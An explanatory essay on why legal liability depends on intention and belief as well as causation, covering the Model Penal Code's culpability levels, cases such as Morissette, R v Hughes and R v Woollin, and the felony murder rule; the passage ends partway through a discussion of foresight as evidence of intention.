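# Why legal liability depends on what a person believed and intended, and not only on what they caused

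## What the law asks besides who caused the harm

A person who is legally liable for a wrong can be punished or made to pay compensation. In English and American law, causing a harm is seldom enough to make a person liable for it. Courts also consider what the person intended, knew or foresaw, or what a reasonable person in the same position would have foreseen. Criminal lawyers use the term actus reus for the conduct and any result that an offence requires, and mens rea for the state of mind it requires.

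The penalty for causing a death can depend heavily on the person's state of mind. Suppose five drivers each hit and kill a pedestrian at 30 miles an hour. The first wants the pedestrian dead. The second is escaping from a robbery and knows that the person standing in the only way out will almost certainly die. The third sees that someone might step out but keeps going to save a minute. The fourth is looking at a phone and never notices the crossing. The fifth is driving carefully and watching the road when the pedestrian jumps out from behind a barrier. A post-mortem would find the same cause of death in all five cases, but the penalties range from life imprisonment to none.

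### Conduct and cause

Much of the vocabulary for sorting these drivers comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for legislatures. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practicing lawyers and professors, adopted it in 1962 and reissued it with explanatory notes in 1985. The Code has no legal force of its own, but its foreword lists thirty-four states whose new criminal codes drew on it in some part. Federal criminal law has no such general scheme. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mens Rea*, courts apply presumptions when a federal statute leaves the mental requirement unclear.

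Under the Code, a person is guilty only if they acted voluntarily or failed to do something that the law required and they were physically able to do. A driver whose leg jerks in a first, unforeseeable seizure has not acted voluntarily, but one who knew they had seizures and drove anyway may be liable, because starting to drive was voluntary.

Courts then assess causation in two steps. The first is to decide whether the conduct was a factual cause, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. In the driver's case, the court asks whether the pedestrian would still have died without the driver's act. This "but for" test is the main test in both criminal law and tort (the law of civil wrongs, under which victims sue for compensation), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. It has exceptions. If two cars strike the pedestrian at the same moment,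 each hard enough to kill, neither driver's act was necessary for the death, but courts still hold both drivers liable.

The but-for test also counts far too many things as causes. The pedestrian would have lived if a friend had not phoned and delayed the walk by a minute. Courts therefore also require a legal cause, which American lawyers call a proximate cause. This is a factual cause that the law treats as close enough to the harm to support liability, and it has no precise definition. In *Road Traffic*, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) tells prosecutors in England and Wales that the driving need not be the sole or even a substantial cause of the death, but must be more than a trivial cause and more than background to what really killed the victim. Court decisions have settled some situations. A driver who hits someone with an abnormally thin skull has legally caused the death, even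 if a person with an ordinary skull would have survived. But if a driver breaks someone's leg and a freak flood drowns the victim on the way to hospital, the driver has not legally caused the death.

Intention already matters here, even though the question seems to be about physical events. An old common-law maxim holds that no harm is too remote if the defendant intended it, but this is too strong, because courts also refuse liability when the harm comes about in a freakish way. Suppose a driver tries to run over and kill a neighbour but misses, and the neighbour runs into the next street, where a falling piano kills him. He would be alive if the driver had not attacked him, and the driver wanted him dead, but hardly anyone would call this murder rather than attempted murder. The Code handles such cases by comparing what happened with what the actor had in mind. If the only difference is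 that a different person died, it does not matter. Otherwise, the harm must be of the same kind as the one intended, and not "too remote or accidental in its occurrence to have a [just] bearing" on liability. The drafters themselves included the bracketed "just", and in doing so they come close to admitting that the limit is a moral judgement.

### Four states of mind

Section 2.02 of the Code sets out four levels of culpability. For a result such as death, the tests are these:

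- A person acts purposely when it is that person's "conscious object" to cause the result.
- A person acts knowingly when aware that the result is "practically certain" to follow.
- A person acts recklessly on consciously disregarding "a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of the result, where the disregard is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in that situation.
- A person acts negligently when he or she should be aware of such a risk, and the failure to perceive it is a gross deviation from the care that a reasonable person would take.

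English lawyers use "direct intention" for what the Code calls purpose, and "oblique intention" for cases where a person knows that a result is virtually certain but does not aim at it. Justice Elena Kagan illustrated both with examples of drivers in *Borden v. United States* (2021), a sentencing case. One steers straight at a neighbour he hates. The other, driving a getaway car, sees a pedestrian ahead and keeps going, though he would have preferred an empty road. Kagan, writing for four of the nine justices, thought that both had used force "against" a person within the meaning of the statute, and that a merely reckless driver had not. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting with three others, replied with the example of a driver who goes through a neighbourhood at 80 miles an hour and paralyses a child. He did not dispute that recklessness differs from knowledge, but he disagreed that the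 word "against" in this statute marked the difference.

The risk-taker and the inattentive driver ran the same risk, but only the risk-taker was aware of it. Lawyers call purpose and knowledge subjective tests because they depend on what the person actually wanted or believed, while negligence is an objective test because it depends on what a reasonable person would have perceived. Recklessness combines the two, since the driver must actually be aware of the risk, but the driver's own opinion that it was worth taking does not settle whether it was. An ambulance driver who runs a red light with a dying patient aboard knows of the danger but is not necessarily reckless, because the Code requires the court to consider the purpose of the conduct.

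The Code's homicide article, reproduced in H2O's *MPC Article 210 (Criminal Homicide)*, grades the crime by these levels. Killing purposely or knowingly is murder, a felony of the first degree. Killing recklessly is manslaughter, a felony of the second degree, unless the circumstances show extreme indifference to the value of human life, which makes it murder. Killing negligently is a felony of the third degree, while the careful driver has committed no criminal homicide.

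English law reaches roughly the same order through different rules. A driver who kills someone by using a car as a weapon is guilty of murder if he meant to kill or to cause grievous bodily harm. The getaway driver may also be guilty of murder, if the jury finds that he intended either result. The English courts took decades to settle how foresight bears on that finding. The risk-taker can be charged with manslaughter if the risk of death was very high, but the more common charge is causing death by dangerous driving. The maximum sentence for that offence rose from 14 years to life for offences committed after 28 June 2022, according to the Sentencing Council's *Causing death by dangerous driving*.

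The inattentive driver's liability depends on how bad the lapse was. Driving is careless when it falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver. It is dangerous when it falls far below that standard and the danger would have been obvious to such a driver. The CPS gives the examples of momentary inattention through phone use, which may be careless, and reading messages while avoidably and dangerously distracted, which may be dangerous. Both tests are objective, so a beginner gets no allowance for lack of skill. But courts also take some account of what the particular driver knew, such as that the brakes were faulty. A death is not itself evidence of bad driving, and prosecutors must judge the driving by the nature of the error, regardless of its consequences.

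### Element by element

An offence can require a different mental state for each element of its definition, whether that element is conduct, a surrounding circumstance or a result. Suppose a driver deliberately runs over a shape in the road, thinking it is a heap of sacks, and kills a sleeping man. The driver meant to run over the shape but did not mean to kill a person. Whether the killing was reckless, negligent or neither depends on whether the driver suspected, or should have suspected, that the shape was a man. Under the Code, being aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless the person actually believes that it does not, so a driver who was nearly certain that the shape was a man would be treated as knowing it.

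The same approach applies to justifications. A driver might deliberately run down and kill an apparent attacker, in the sincere but grossly careless belief that there is no other way to stay alive. The American Law Institute's explanatory note on section 2.02 treats this driver as negligent, because the least culpable state of mind on any material element determines the grade of the offence.

A 2006 statute made it a crime to cause death by driving while uninsured. Driving uninsured is an offence of strict liability, meaning that the prosecution need not prove fault as to at least one element, so a driver is guilty even if a broker's mistake left them uninsured. English courts had to decide separately whether the prosecution must also prove fault for the death. In *R v Williams* (2010), an uninsured driver keeping within a 30-mile-an-hour limit killed a pedestrian who had jumped over the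 central reservation and stepped in front of the car. Everyone agreed that the driver could not have avoided him. The jury asked the judge two questions that showed its unease, then convicted as directed, and the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction.

The point reached the UK Supreme Court three years later in *R v Hughes*, the case of an uninsured man whose camper van had been hit by an oncoming driver under the influence of heroin. In the court's judgment, Hughes and Toulson (2013) described the prosecution's reading of the offence as a rare case of "double strict liability", since it required no fault for either the missing insurance or the death. Counsel for the Crown had conceded that the offence would not cover the death of a pedestrian bent on suicide, and the judges could find no principled place to stop after that concession. The court unanimously allowed the appeal. A conviction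 now requires that some fault in the control of the car contributed to the death, even if the driver's failure to insure was wholly innocent.

The statute did not expressly require fault in the driving, and the camper van's presence on the road passed the but-for test. But the court interpreted the words "causes the death of another person by driving" as requiring fault. Fault and causation are therefore less separate than the textbook division suggests.

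Motive is different from intention. A driver who kills a relative to inherit a house and one who kills a relative to end a painful illness have different motives, but both act purposely. The Third Circuit's *Mental States* (2021), a set of model jury instructions for one group of American federal courts, defines motive as what prompts a person to act. Motive, whether good or bad, does not determine guilt, but it may help a jury decide what the person intended.

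### Punishment and compensation

Although the pedestrian dies in every version, the driver's state of mind matters, largely because a criminal conviction condemns the person as well as imposing a penalty. The Code allows strict liability only for minor violations punishable by at most a fine, on the theory that these carry no such condemnation.

Tort law serves a different purpose, which is to decide who bears the cost of an injury. The pedestrian's family suffers the same loss whether the driver killed deliberately or was looking at a phone, and either driver will owe compensation, though American courts may add punitive damages for deliberate wrongs. Ordinary negligence is enough for liability, so a small lapse that falls short of the Code's "gross deviation" can still cost a driver, or the driver's insurer, a great deal of money. The careful driver normally owes nothing, and even a negligent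 one pays only for the kind of harm that a reasonable person in the driver's place could have foreseen. Hughes and Toulson relied on this contrast between tort and criminal law. The uninsured man's real wrong was to leave other motorists to pay his share of the cost of compensation, but the prosecution wanted to punish him for a homicide.

In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, including the mental one, while a civil claimant usually has to show only that their account is more likely than not. A driver can therefore be acquitted of a crime and still have to pay damages for the same harm.

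### Proving a state of mind

Nobody can observe an intention, and few defendants admit to a guilty one, so juries have to infer intent from other evidence. Under the Third Circuit instructions, they may consider what the defendant said, did and failed to do, and the surrounding circumstances. In the driver's case, this evidence might include a threat sent the week before, a failure to brake, or a turn towards the pavement. However, American judges must not invite jurors to infer guilt from a defendant's silence after the defendant has been arrested and warned of the right to remain silent.

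Jurors may also infer what a driver foresaw from what an ordinary person would have realised. If anyone at the wheel would have seen that the pedestrian was going to die, jurors may conclude that this driver probably saw it too, but they are not required to. England has the same rule in section 8 of the *Criminal Justice Act 1967*, under which a jury need not infer that a person intended or foresaw a result merely because it was the natural and probable consequence of the act, and must decide on all the evidence. A reasonable person's foresight is therefore only evidence of what the driver foresaw. A driver who truly failed to see the obvious has a defence to any charge that requires foresight, though a jury may not believe the driver.

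The outcome can also affect the punishment when the driver's state of mind and driving are exactly the same, but the pedestrian steps back in time. When the Supreme Court decided *Hughes*, the maximum prison sentence for dangerous driving was two years if nobody was hurt and fourteen if somebody was killed. Yet the driver who aims at a neighbour and misses is guilty of attempted murder without having harmed anyone, and the inattentive driver is guilty of a homicide without having believed or intended anything wicked. What does a belief or an intention add to having caused harm, and can either the mental state or the harm support liability without the other?

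## Morissette v. United States: why punishment usually needs a guilty mind

In December 1948, a scrap-iron collector named Morissette went deer hunting on an Air Force practice range in Michigan but did not get a deer. To pay for the trip, he loaded three tons of spent practice-bomb casings onto his truck, flattened them with a tractor and sold them for $84. The Air Force had dumped the casings in heaps, where some had been rusting for at least four years. Morissette took them in broad daylight. When investigators came, he told them everything he had done and said he had thought nobody wanted the casings. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in his case, *Morissette v. United States* (1952), became the leading American authority on when a crime requires a guilty mind.

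The federal statute applied to anyone who "embezzles, steals, purloins, or knowingly converts" government property. Converting property means treating someone else's property as one's own. Morissette's lawyer wanted to argue that he had honestly believed the casings were abandoned, but the trial judge would not allow it. The judge thought it was enough for a conviction that Morissette had meant to take the casings and that they were on government land. The jury convicted him, and the judge imposed two months in prison or a $200 fine. The Court of Appeals upheld the conviction because Congress had not expressly required criminal intent for conversion.

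The Supreme Court reversed Morissette's conviction without dissent. Justice Robert Jackson explained that the trial judge had confused intending to take the casings, which Morissette certainly did, with intending to deprive an owner of them. Jackson read "knowingly" as requiring knowledge of the facts that made the taking a conversion, and a person who believes that property is abandoned does not know those facts. The jury should have decided whether Morissette believed the casings were abandoned, and it might have disbelieved him, since he knew whose land he was on and never asked permission.

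Morissette's belief determined whether he was guilty of theft, but under tort law he would have been liable to the government either way. Someone who takes another person's property by honest mistake must still return it or pay for it, and Jackson remarked that the trial judge's instructions might have been appropriate in a civil suit.

### Why the Court required intent

The government relied on two Supreme Court decisions from 1922 about narcotics statutes that did not mention knowledge. In one, *United States v. Balint*, the Court held that prosecutors did not have to show that the sellers knew they were selling a prohibited drug. Chief Justice William Howard Taft reasoned that requiring such proof would obstruct the purpose of the statute. Jackson found this circular, because requiring intent obstructs a statute only if its purpose was to convict people without proof of intent. He also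 noted that every federal crime is statutory, so if omitting intent from a statute always removed the requirement, no federal crime would require mens rea unless Congress had expressly preserved it.

Jackson's own explanation was historical. Theft was a crime long before legislatures wrote criminal codes, and state courts had consistently required intent for it even when a code did not mention intent. When Congress borrows an old legal term, he argued, it presumably adopts the term's settled meaning. The narcotics offences were new, so Congress had no settled meaning to adopt.

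Justice Jackson placed *Balint* among what lawyers call "public welfare offences". Powerful machinery, fast traffic, crowded cities and the wide distribution of food and drugs had made carelessness more dangerous, and legislatures responded with regulations backed by criminal penalties. As early as 1849, a Connecticut court held that a tavernkeeper could be guilty of selling liquor to a habitual drunkard even if he did not know the buyer was one. Massachusetts courts ruled the same way on sellers of adulterated milk in the 1860s. Such offences often consist of neglect rather than aggression, and many create a danger without injuring anyone. The accused can usually avoid them by taking reasonable care. Penalties are commonly small, and a conviction, unlike one for theft, does no grave damage to the offender's reputation.

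The Court had already applied this reasoning to company officers. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), it upheld the conviction of the head of a drug company that had shipped adulterated and misbranded drugs, although prosecutors had not shown that he knew of any wrongdoing. In *United States v. Park* (1975), it reinstated the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents that inspectors had found in a Baltimore warehouse. Park had delegated the cleaning to subordinates, but he had the authority to see that they did it. The Court allowed a defence for an officer who was powerless to prevent the violation, so this liability still depends partly on what the person could have done.

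Jackson admitted he had no precise test, and some of the cases did not fit his description well. For example, a seller convicted under the statute in *Balint* could go to prison for up to five years, which is not a small penalty. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, whose New York opinions Jackson cited with approval, had been more careful. He upheld moderate fines for unintended violations of a labour law but left open whether a legislature could also punish them with prison.

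### The presumption in later cases

The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, reached a similar position in *Sweet v Parsley* (1969). Stephanie Sweet, a schoolteacher, let rooms in a farmhouse and visited only occasionally. Her tenants smoked cannabis there, and magistrates convicted her of being concerned in the management of premises used for that purpose, though she knew nothing about it. The Lords quashed the conviction. Lord Reid held that when a section creating an offence does not mention mens rea (a guilty mind), courts must presume that Parliament meant to require it and must read in words to that effect. He thought the presumption was easier to displace for regulatory offences that carry little stigma.

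The presumption is a rule about interpreting statutes, so a legislature can override it by making its intention clear. In practice, the outcome often depends on which facts the accused must know. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a man with an unregistered machine gun was guilty only if he knew that the weapon could fire automatically. Guns are dangerous, but many Americans own them lawfully, so knowing that one has a gun is not enough to alert a person to a possible crime.

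*Rehaif v. United States* (2019) applied the presumption to a person's legal status. Federal law bars several groups from possessing guns, including people in the country unlawfully, and punishes anyone who "knowingly violates" the ban. Hamid Rehaif had come to the United States on a student visa, lost his place at university because of poor grades, and later fired guns at a shooting range. The trial judge told jurors it did not matter whether he knew he was in the country unlawfully. The Supreme Court disagreed, seven to two, because his immigration status made an otherwise ordinary visit to a shooting range a crime. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, warned that the ruling would burden prosecutors and reopen many convictions.

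That burden is lighter in cases against convicted felons, whom the same law bars from having guns. According to KERO's *Supreme Court issues ruling clarifying criminal law procedure*, the Court later upheld the conviction of Gregory Greer, who argued for the first time on appeal that prosecutors never proved he knew he was a felon. People with felony convictions ordinarily know about them, so a defendant who raises the point late must show that he could have presented some evidence that he didn't know.

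The defendants in *Ruan v. United States* (2022) were doctors who had prescribed opioids. Doctors are authorised to prescribe controlled drugs for a legitimate medical purpose, but an unauthorised prescription is drug dealing. The government proposed that a doctor should avoid conviction only by making an objectively reasonable effort to stay within proper practice. The Court rejected this test because guilt would then depend on what a hypothetical reasonable doctor thought. Once a doctor produces evidence of being authorised, prosecutors must prove that the doctor knew the prescription was unauthorised or intended it to be.

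Jackson's argument about borrowed terms can also work against a defendant. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a contractor who had won public painting contracts by lying about where he would buy supplies argued that federal fraud requires intent to cause the victim economic loss. The Supreme Court found no settled common-law rule to that effect that Congress could have adopted, and it upheld his conviction.

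### Desert, fair opportunity and deterrence

These cases establish a presumption for judges to follow, but they do not show that it is a good one. Jackson compared the requirement of intent to a child's "But I didn't mean to". Perhaps the simplest argument for the requirement is that people who have done nothing blameworthy do not deserve punishment. This explains why stigma matters so much in the cases. A small fine for selling watery milk is closer to a tax on a mistake, whereas a theft conviction marks someone as dishonest.

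Desert does not fully explain *Morissette*, though. A man who takes three tons of metal from government land without asking anyone has arguably been careless, and carelessness may deserve some blame. The argument from desert rules out punishing blameless people, but a further argument is needed to show that theft should require knowledge rather than negligence. One possible argument is that it would be false to call a merely careless person a thief.

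Barbara Wootton, a social scientist and magistrate, rejected altogether the idea that punishment should depend on what an offender deserves. In *Crime and the Criminal Law* (1963), she argued that criminal courts exist to prevent harmful acts. The harm is the same whether someone acts from malice, through negligence or by accident, so she saw no reason to prohibit only malicious acts. She thought the offender's state of mind should matter after conviction, when the court chooses the measure most likely to prevent a repetition. Someone who caused harm purely by accident might need no measure.

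H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, accepted that prevention is the general aim of punishment but denied that this aim settles whom the state may punish. In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), he argued that people should be punished only if they had the capacity and a fair opportunity to obey the law. People who can avoid punishment by choosing to obey can plan their lives with some confidence that the state will leave them alone. Under Wootton's scheme, any accident could bring a person before a court with power to impose compulsory treatment, and the person could do little to prevent it. I find Hart's argument stronger than an appeal to desert alone, because it gives even people who don't care about retribution a reason to want the law to require a guilty mind.

 

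Strict liability can be compatible with giving people a fair opportunity to avoid punishment. A dairy owner chooses the trade, knows the rules and can test the milk, and the defence in *Park* protects an officer who was powerless to prevent the violation. Sweet had less opportunity, because she could hardly have supervised what her tenants smoked. Defenders of strict liability can answer that she was free not to let rooms, but it is not obviously fair to make someone give up a lawful activity to avoid punishment.

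Jeremy Bentham gave another argument for requiring a guilty mind in 1789. He argued that punishing people who act unintentionally is pointless, because the threat of punishment could not have deterred them from causing harm they did not foresee. Hart agreed with Bentham's conclusion but thought the argument failed. It shows at most that the threat does not deter people while they are making an honest mistake. Punishing them might still deter others, including people who would otherwise break the law and falsely claim afterwards that they had made a mistake.

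Strict liability might also change what people do before they make a mistake. The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom pointed out in 1960 that people may take more care if they know that no excuse will help them, and that those who cannot manage the risk may leave the activity. This argument has some force even against Morissette. A rule that ignored his belief would have given scrap collectors a strong reason to ask before loading the truck, which would have taken little effort.

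But the incentive works only if people can do something to comply with the law. In *Lim Chin Aik v The Queen* (1963), a man had stayed in Singapore in breach of an order that nobody had published or shown to him. The Privy Council, which heard appeals from British territories, quashed his conviction because strict liability could not help enforce an order he had no way to discover. Too much care can also do harm. A pharmacist who risks prison for every undetectable fault in a drug may stop selling useful drugs.

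A more practical reason prosecutors have to favour strict liability is that knowledge is hard to prove. Baron Parke, an English judge, gave this reason in 1846 when he held a dealer liable for adulterated tobacco that the dealer had no cause to suspect. He said that officers would very seldom be able to prove knowledge if the law required it. But juries can infer knowledge from circumstances, and the difficulty of proving a mental state does not make it irrelevant. The Supreme Court of Canada adopted a compromise in *R v Sault Ste Marie* (1978), a pollution case. For many regulatory offences, Canadian prosecutors need to prove only the prohibited act, but the accused can avoid conviction by showing that they took all reasonable care.

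### Felony murder

The felony murder rule is a much harsher exception, because it applies to one of the gravest crimes. Under the rule, a person who takes part in a felony such as robbery can be guilty of murder if someone dies as a result, even if they didn't intend or foresee a death. In its July 2026 update, *Felony Murder* (Ghandnoosh, Stammen and Budaci, 2022), a report for an advocacy group that wants to abolish the rule, lists it in federal law, the District of Columbia and every state except Hawaii and Kentucky. The report lists seven of those 48 states as requiring some culpable state of mind about the killing itself.

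The prosecution must still prove a guilty mind for the robbery, but the rule treats that guilty mind as sufficient for the death as well. As Wayne LaFave, an American criminal law scholar, described it, the reasoning is that a felon is a bad person who has caused a bad result, so the law need not worry that the result was much worse than the one intended. *Morissette* supports the opposite approach, since Jackson would not accept proof that the defendant intended to take the casings as a substitute for proof that he intended to steal them.

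Defenders of the rule usually argue that robbers will be more careful, or will not rob at all, if they know that any death will count as murder. This is Wasserstrom's deterrence argument applied to violent crime. Ghandnoosh and colleagues cite a working paper by the law professor Anup Malani that analysed state homicide and arrest data from 1970 to 1998 and found no significant reduction in deaths during felonies. A thesis covering the same period found no consistent relationship between the rule and crime rates. Such studies cannot exclude a small effect, but that would be a weak reason for a life sentence.

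A better defence of the felony-murder rule might rest on desert. Guyora Binder, a law professor who has criticised the rule's broader forms, has argued that someone who negligently kills in pursuit of a further wicked aim deserves more blame than someone who kills by negligence alone. Surveys that Paul Robinson and John Darley conducted in the early 1990s partly support this view. Respondents wanted a heavier sentence for an unintended killing during a felony than for the felony by itself, but a lighter one than for murder, which is an argument for an intermediate offence. The argument from desert is also hard to extend to an accomplice such as Emmanuel Mendoza, who at 19 helped lure a robbery victim to a meeting in California. Mendoza was unarmed, but he received life without parole for murder. The man who shot the victim during a struggle was convicted of manslaughter and can apply for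 parole.

England abolished felony murder in 1957, and the Supreme Court of Canada struck down Canada's version in 1990, holding that a murder conviction requires subjective foresight of death. American reform has been slower. The *Model Penal Code* rejects the full rule but lets jurors presume extreme recklessness from participation in certain felonies, unless the evidence rebuts it. Michigan's Supreme Court went further in 1980 and required at least wanton disregard of the likelihood of death. Even so, more than 1,000 people in Michigan were serving life without parole for felony murder in 2019, partly because prosecutors find that standard fairly easy to meet. California now holds accomplices liable only if they intended to kill and assisted in the killing, or played a major part in the felony with reckless indifference to life.

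The most prominent ruling of 2026 was *Commonwealth v. Derek Lee*. In that case, Pennsylvania's highest court barred mandatory life without parole for felony murder on 26 March (Pennsylvania Prison Society, 2026). The court held that the sentence violated the state constitution's ban on "cruel punishments" because it took no account of individual culpability. It gave legislators 120 days to write a new sentencing law, but they missed the deadline (Altoona Mirror, *Second-degree murder sentencing in spotlight*, 2026). They had still not passed one by 10 September, when *Will PA End Life Sentences for Second-Degree Murder?* (Dean, 2026) reviewed the proposals. The ruling changed the sentence but not the definition of the crime, so a robber in Pennsylvania can still be guilty of murder for a death that nobody intended.

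In autumn 2026, a Florida appeal court reviewed the convictions of Rhonda Jewell, a babysitter who had left a ten-month-old girl in a car for five hours in summer. The child died. The jury acquitted Jewell of aggravated manslaughter, the only charge for which the judge had told them to look for reckless disregard of the baby's life, but convicted her of third-degree felony murder and the underlying felony. She received 17 years. *Important Judicial Decision in Florida Overturns Felony Murder Conviction* (Hennen, 2026), written for a campaign group, reports that the court overturned both convictions because felony murder cannot rest on a strict liability felony. The jury should have had to decide whether Jewell knowingly left the child in the car.

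Jewell will have a new trial. The child's grandmother, quoted in Action News Jax's *Sitter responsible for baby's hot-car death in 2023* (2026), was dismayed that forgetting could be a defence. Her complaint is close to Wootton's point that the harm is the same whatever the cause. The ruling prevents prosecutors from obtaining a murder conviction without proving any guilty state of mind. It does not make forgetfulness a defence to every charge, since a state can punish fatal negligence as negligence. The Florida decision also doesn't change the law for a robber, whose felony does require intent.

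### The uninsured driver

The prosecution's argument in *R v Hughes*, the case of the uninsured man in the camper van, resembled the felony murder rule on a smaller scale. Prosecutors said the defendant was at fault for being on the road at all, so he should answer for a death his presence had helped cause. A Home Office consultation paper had similarly suggested in 2005 that driving while disqualified was as negligent as any substandard driving. Lords Hughes and Toulson replied that if someone drives well, it is inaccurate to call the driving negligent. Even if the two wrongs were morally equivalent, a careless driver is guilty of causing a death only when the carelessness contributes to it.

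Hughes's driving passed the but-for test, but that did not make it a legal cause of the other driver's death. That driver had been swerving across the road before he hit Hughes's camper van, and he might just as easily have hit a tree. If he had, nobody would say that the person who planted the tree had caused his death.

This shows that mere presence on the road is not enough, but not that fault is necessary. The legal scholars Bob Sullivan and Andrew Simester had suggested an intermediate position, in which a driver who swerves the wrong way in an emergency, or skids on unexpected black ice, might cause a death without being culpable. The judges thought that this would lead to arbitrary distinctions, for instance between natural ice and oil spilled by another motorist. They therefore required something in the driving to be open to proper criticism, even if it did not amount to the offence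 of careless driving. Driving at 34 miles an hour in a 30 zone could be enough if the driver could have stopped in time at 30.

The court's reasoning relies heavily on the seriousness of a homicide conviction. An uninsured driver convicted of this offence would carry the stigma of having killed someone, perhaps a member of his own family, and could go to prison for two years. The judges held that Parliament must use unambiguous language to impose such a penalty without the ordinary requirements of causation. Parliament could have applied the offence to any uninsured driver whose vehicle was involved in a fatal collision, but it wrote "causes". Lord Reid had used a similar presumption in *Sweet v Parsley* to read a mental element into the offence. The court in *Hughes* used it to interpret causation, which is part of the actus reus.

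The decision left the uninsured-driver offence with little practical effect, because causing death by careless driving was already a separate crime with a higher maximum sentence. The offence now adds mainly cases in which a minor lapse contributed to a death. Watson wrote on Oxford University Press's blog that the judgment arguably negates what Parliament created, and reported that the CPS had said in a later case that the offence as written "no longer existed". The judges had accepted that the offence might add relatively little, but they attributed this to Parliament's wording.

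They had also left open whether the same reasoning applied to aggravated vehicle taking, an offence that covers fatal accidents after someone takes a vehicle without permission. In *R v Taylor* (2016), the UK Supreme Court decided that it did. Taylor had taken a truck and collided with a scooter, killing its rider, but the prosecution did not allege any fault in his driving. Although he had taken the truck deliberately, the court did not accept that wrong as the fault required for the death.

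## R v Woollin: when foreseeing a death counts as intending it

In English law a killing is murder only if the killer intended to kill or to cause grievous bodily harm, meaning really serious injury. Most people who attack someone with a weapon plainly intend one or the other. It is less clear whether someone like the getaway driver, who foresees a death without wanting it, intends that death. The leading authority on such cases is the House of Lords' decision in *R v Woollin* (1998).

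Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son, Karl, onto a hard surface. The baby's skull fractured and he died. The prosecution accepted that Woollin had not wanted to kill Karl or injure him seriously, but argued that he had still intended serious harm. The defence said that he had not thought about the consequences at all.

The trial judge first told jurors that they could not infer intention unless serious harm was virtually certain and Woollin appreciated that it was. After an overnight adjournment, the House of Lords recorded, he told them they could find intention if Woollin must have realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The jury convicted Woollin of murder.

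The House of Lords quashed the murder conviction and replaced it with one for manslaughter. Lord Steyn, who gave the main opinion, explained that the phrase "substantial risk" had blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and so between murder and manslaughter. A man can see that he may well hurt a baby badly without thinking it virtually certain. Murder carries a mandatory life sentence, while a judge sentencing for manslaughter can choose anything up to life. The Court of Appeal had thought that the jury would have convicted Woollin of murder even with the right direction. Steyn was less sure, since nobody had suggested that Woollin had ill-treated the child before.

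The direction that the Lords approved is for cases where the defendant may not have wanted the result. Jurors may not find the intention required for murder unless they are sure of two things:

- Death or serious injury was virtually certain to result from what the defendant did, barring some unforeseen intervention.
- The defendant appreciated this at the time.

The requirement that the harm was in fact virtually certain is a little odd in a test of someone's state of mind. Suppose a burglar escaping across a dark roof pushes a guard out of the way, believing there is a hundred-metre drop behind the guard. The drop is only three metres, but the guard lands badly and dies. The burglar thought the guard was certain to die, yet jurors could not use this direction to find intention, because death was not virtually certain. In 2006 the Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and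 Wales, proposed removing this requirement. The Commission's *Homicide law* (2025) reproduces the proposed wording, which depends only on what the defendant thought was virtually certain. The change would seldom affect a verdict, because jurors usually work out what someone foresaw from how obvious it was.

### How the courts arrived at virtual certainty

In *DPP v Smith* (1961), a constable told a driver with stolen goods in his car to stop. The driver accelerated with the constable clinging to the side and swerved through busy traffic until the constable fell in front of another car and was killed. Judges had long told juries that people are presumed to intend the natural and probable consequences of their acts. The presumption is reasonable as a rough guide to evidence, but the House of Lords made it impossible to rebut. Under its ruling, the driver intended serious harm if a reasonable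 person would have realised it was likely, whatever he had actually noticed. According to *R v Moloney* (1985), a later House of Lords decision, many trial judges reportedly ignored the ruling until Parliament reversed it in section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967.

Section 8 did not settle how much a murderer must foresee, or whether foresight could be enough at all. In *Hyam v DPP* (1975), a woman set fire to a rival's house at night, after checking that her former lover was not inside, and two of the rival's children died. She said she had only meant to frighten their mother. The Lords upheld her murder conviction by three to two, but the three judges in the majority gave different reasons, and one thought it was enough that she knew of a serious risk. On that view, the direction in Woollin's trial would have been roughly right, and a driver who killed an oncoming cyclist while overtaking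 in a narrow lane, knowing there was a serious risk of hitting them, could rightly be charged with murder.

*Moloney* narrowed the test. Alistair Moloney, a soldier on leave, had stayed up drinking with his stepfather, whom he loved, after a family party. They raced to see who could load a shotgun faster. Moloney won, his stepfather dared him to pull the trigger, and he did, killing him from about six feet away. Moloney said he had not aimed and never thought he might hurt anyone. The trial judge told the jury that people intend whatever they foresee will probably happen, and the jury convicted Moloney of murder. The Lords substituted a conviction for manslaughter. Lord Bridge thought the jury only had to decide whether Moloney realised that the gun was pointing at his stepfather's head. If he did, he intended to kill in the everyday sense, and if he didn't, he had not foreseen any injury.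 Lord Bridge thought the judge's remarks about probable consequences could only confuse the jury.

Bridge suggested that, in the rare cases where foresight matters, jurors should ask whether death or serious injury was a "natural consequence" of the act and whether the defendant foresaw it as one. He meant a consequence that was close to certain, but the phrase did not make this clear. A year later, in *R v Hancock and Shankland*, the Lords considered the case of two striking miners who had pushed a concrete block off a bridge to stop a colleague from getting to work. The block killed the driver of the colleague's taxi. The jury had convicted the miners of murder after hearing Bridge's two questions, and the Lords accepted that the questions were misleading because they did not mention probability.

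Lord Lane, the Lord Chief Justice, then wrote the virtual certainty direction in *R v Nedrick* (1986). The defendant had poured paraffin through a front door and set it alight, killing a child. The facts were very like those of *Hyam*, but the test was much stricter. In *Woollin* the Lords adopted Lane's direction almost unchanged, replacing "infer" with "find".

Steyn admitted that the test would let some dangerous people escape a murder conviction. He gave the example of a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the bomb disposal team. The terrorist may know that someone will try to defuse the bomb, but does not foresee that person's death as a virtual certainty. Steyn thought a manslaughter conviction, which can carry a life sentence, was an adequate response.

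### Intention itself, or evidence of it?

The direction tells jurors when they may not find intention, but not whether they must find it once both requirements are met. Steyn seemed to think they must, since he wrote that under *Nedrick* "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". But Bridge had insisted in *Moloney* that foresight is only evidence from which jurors may conclude that someone intended a result.

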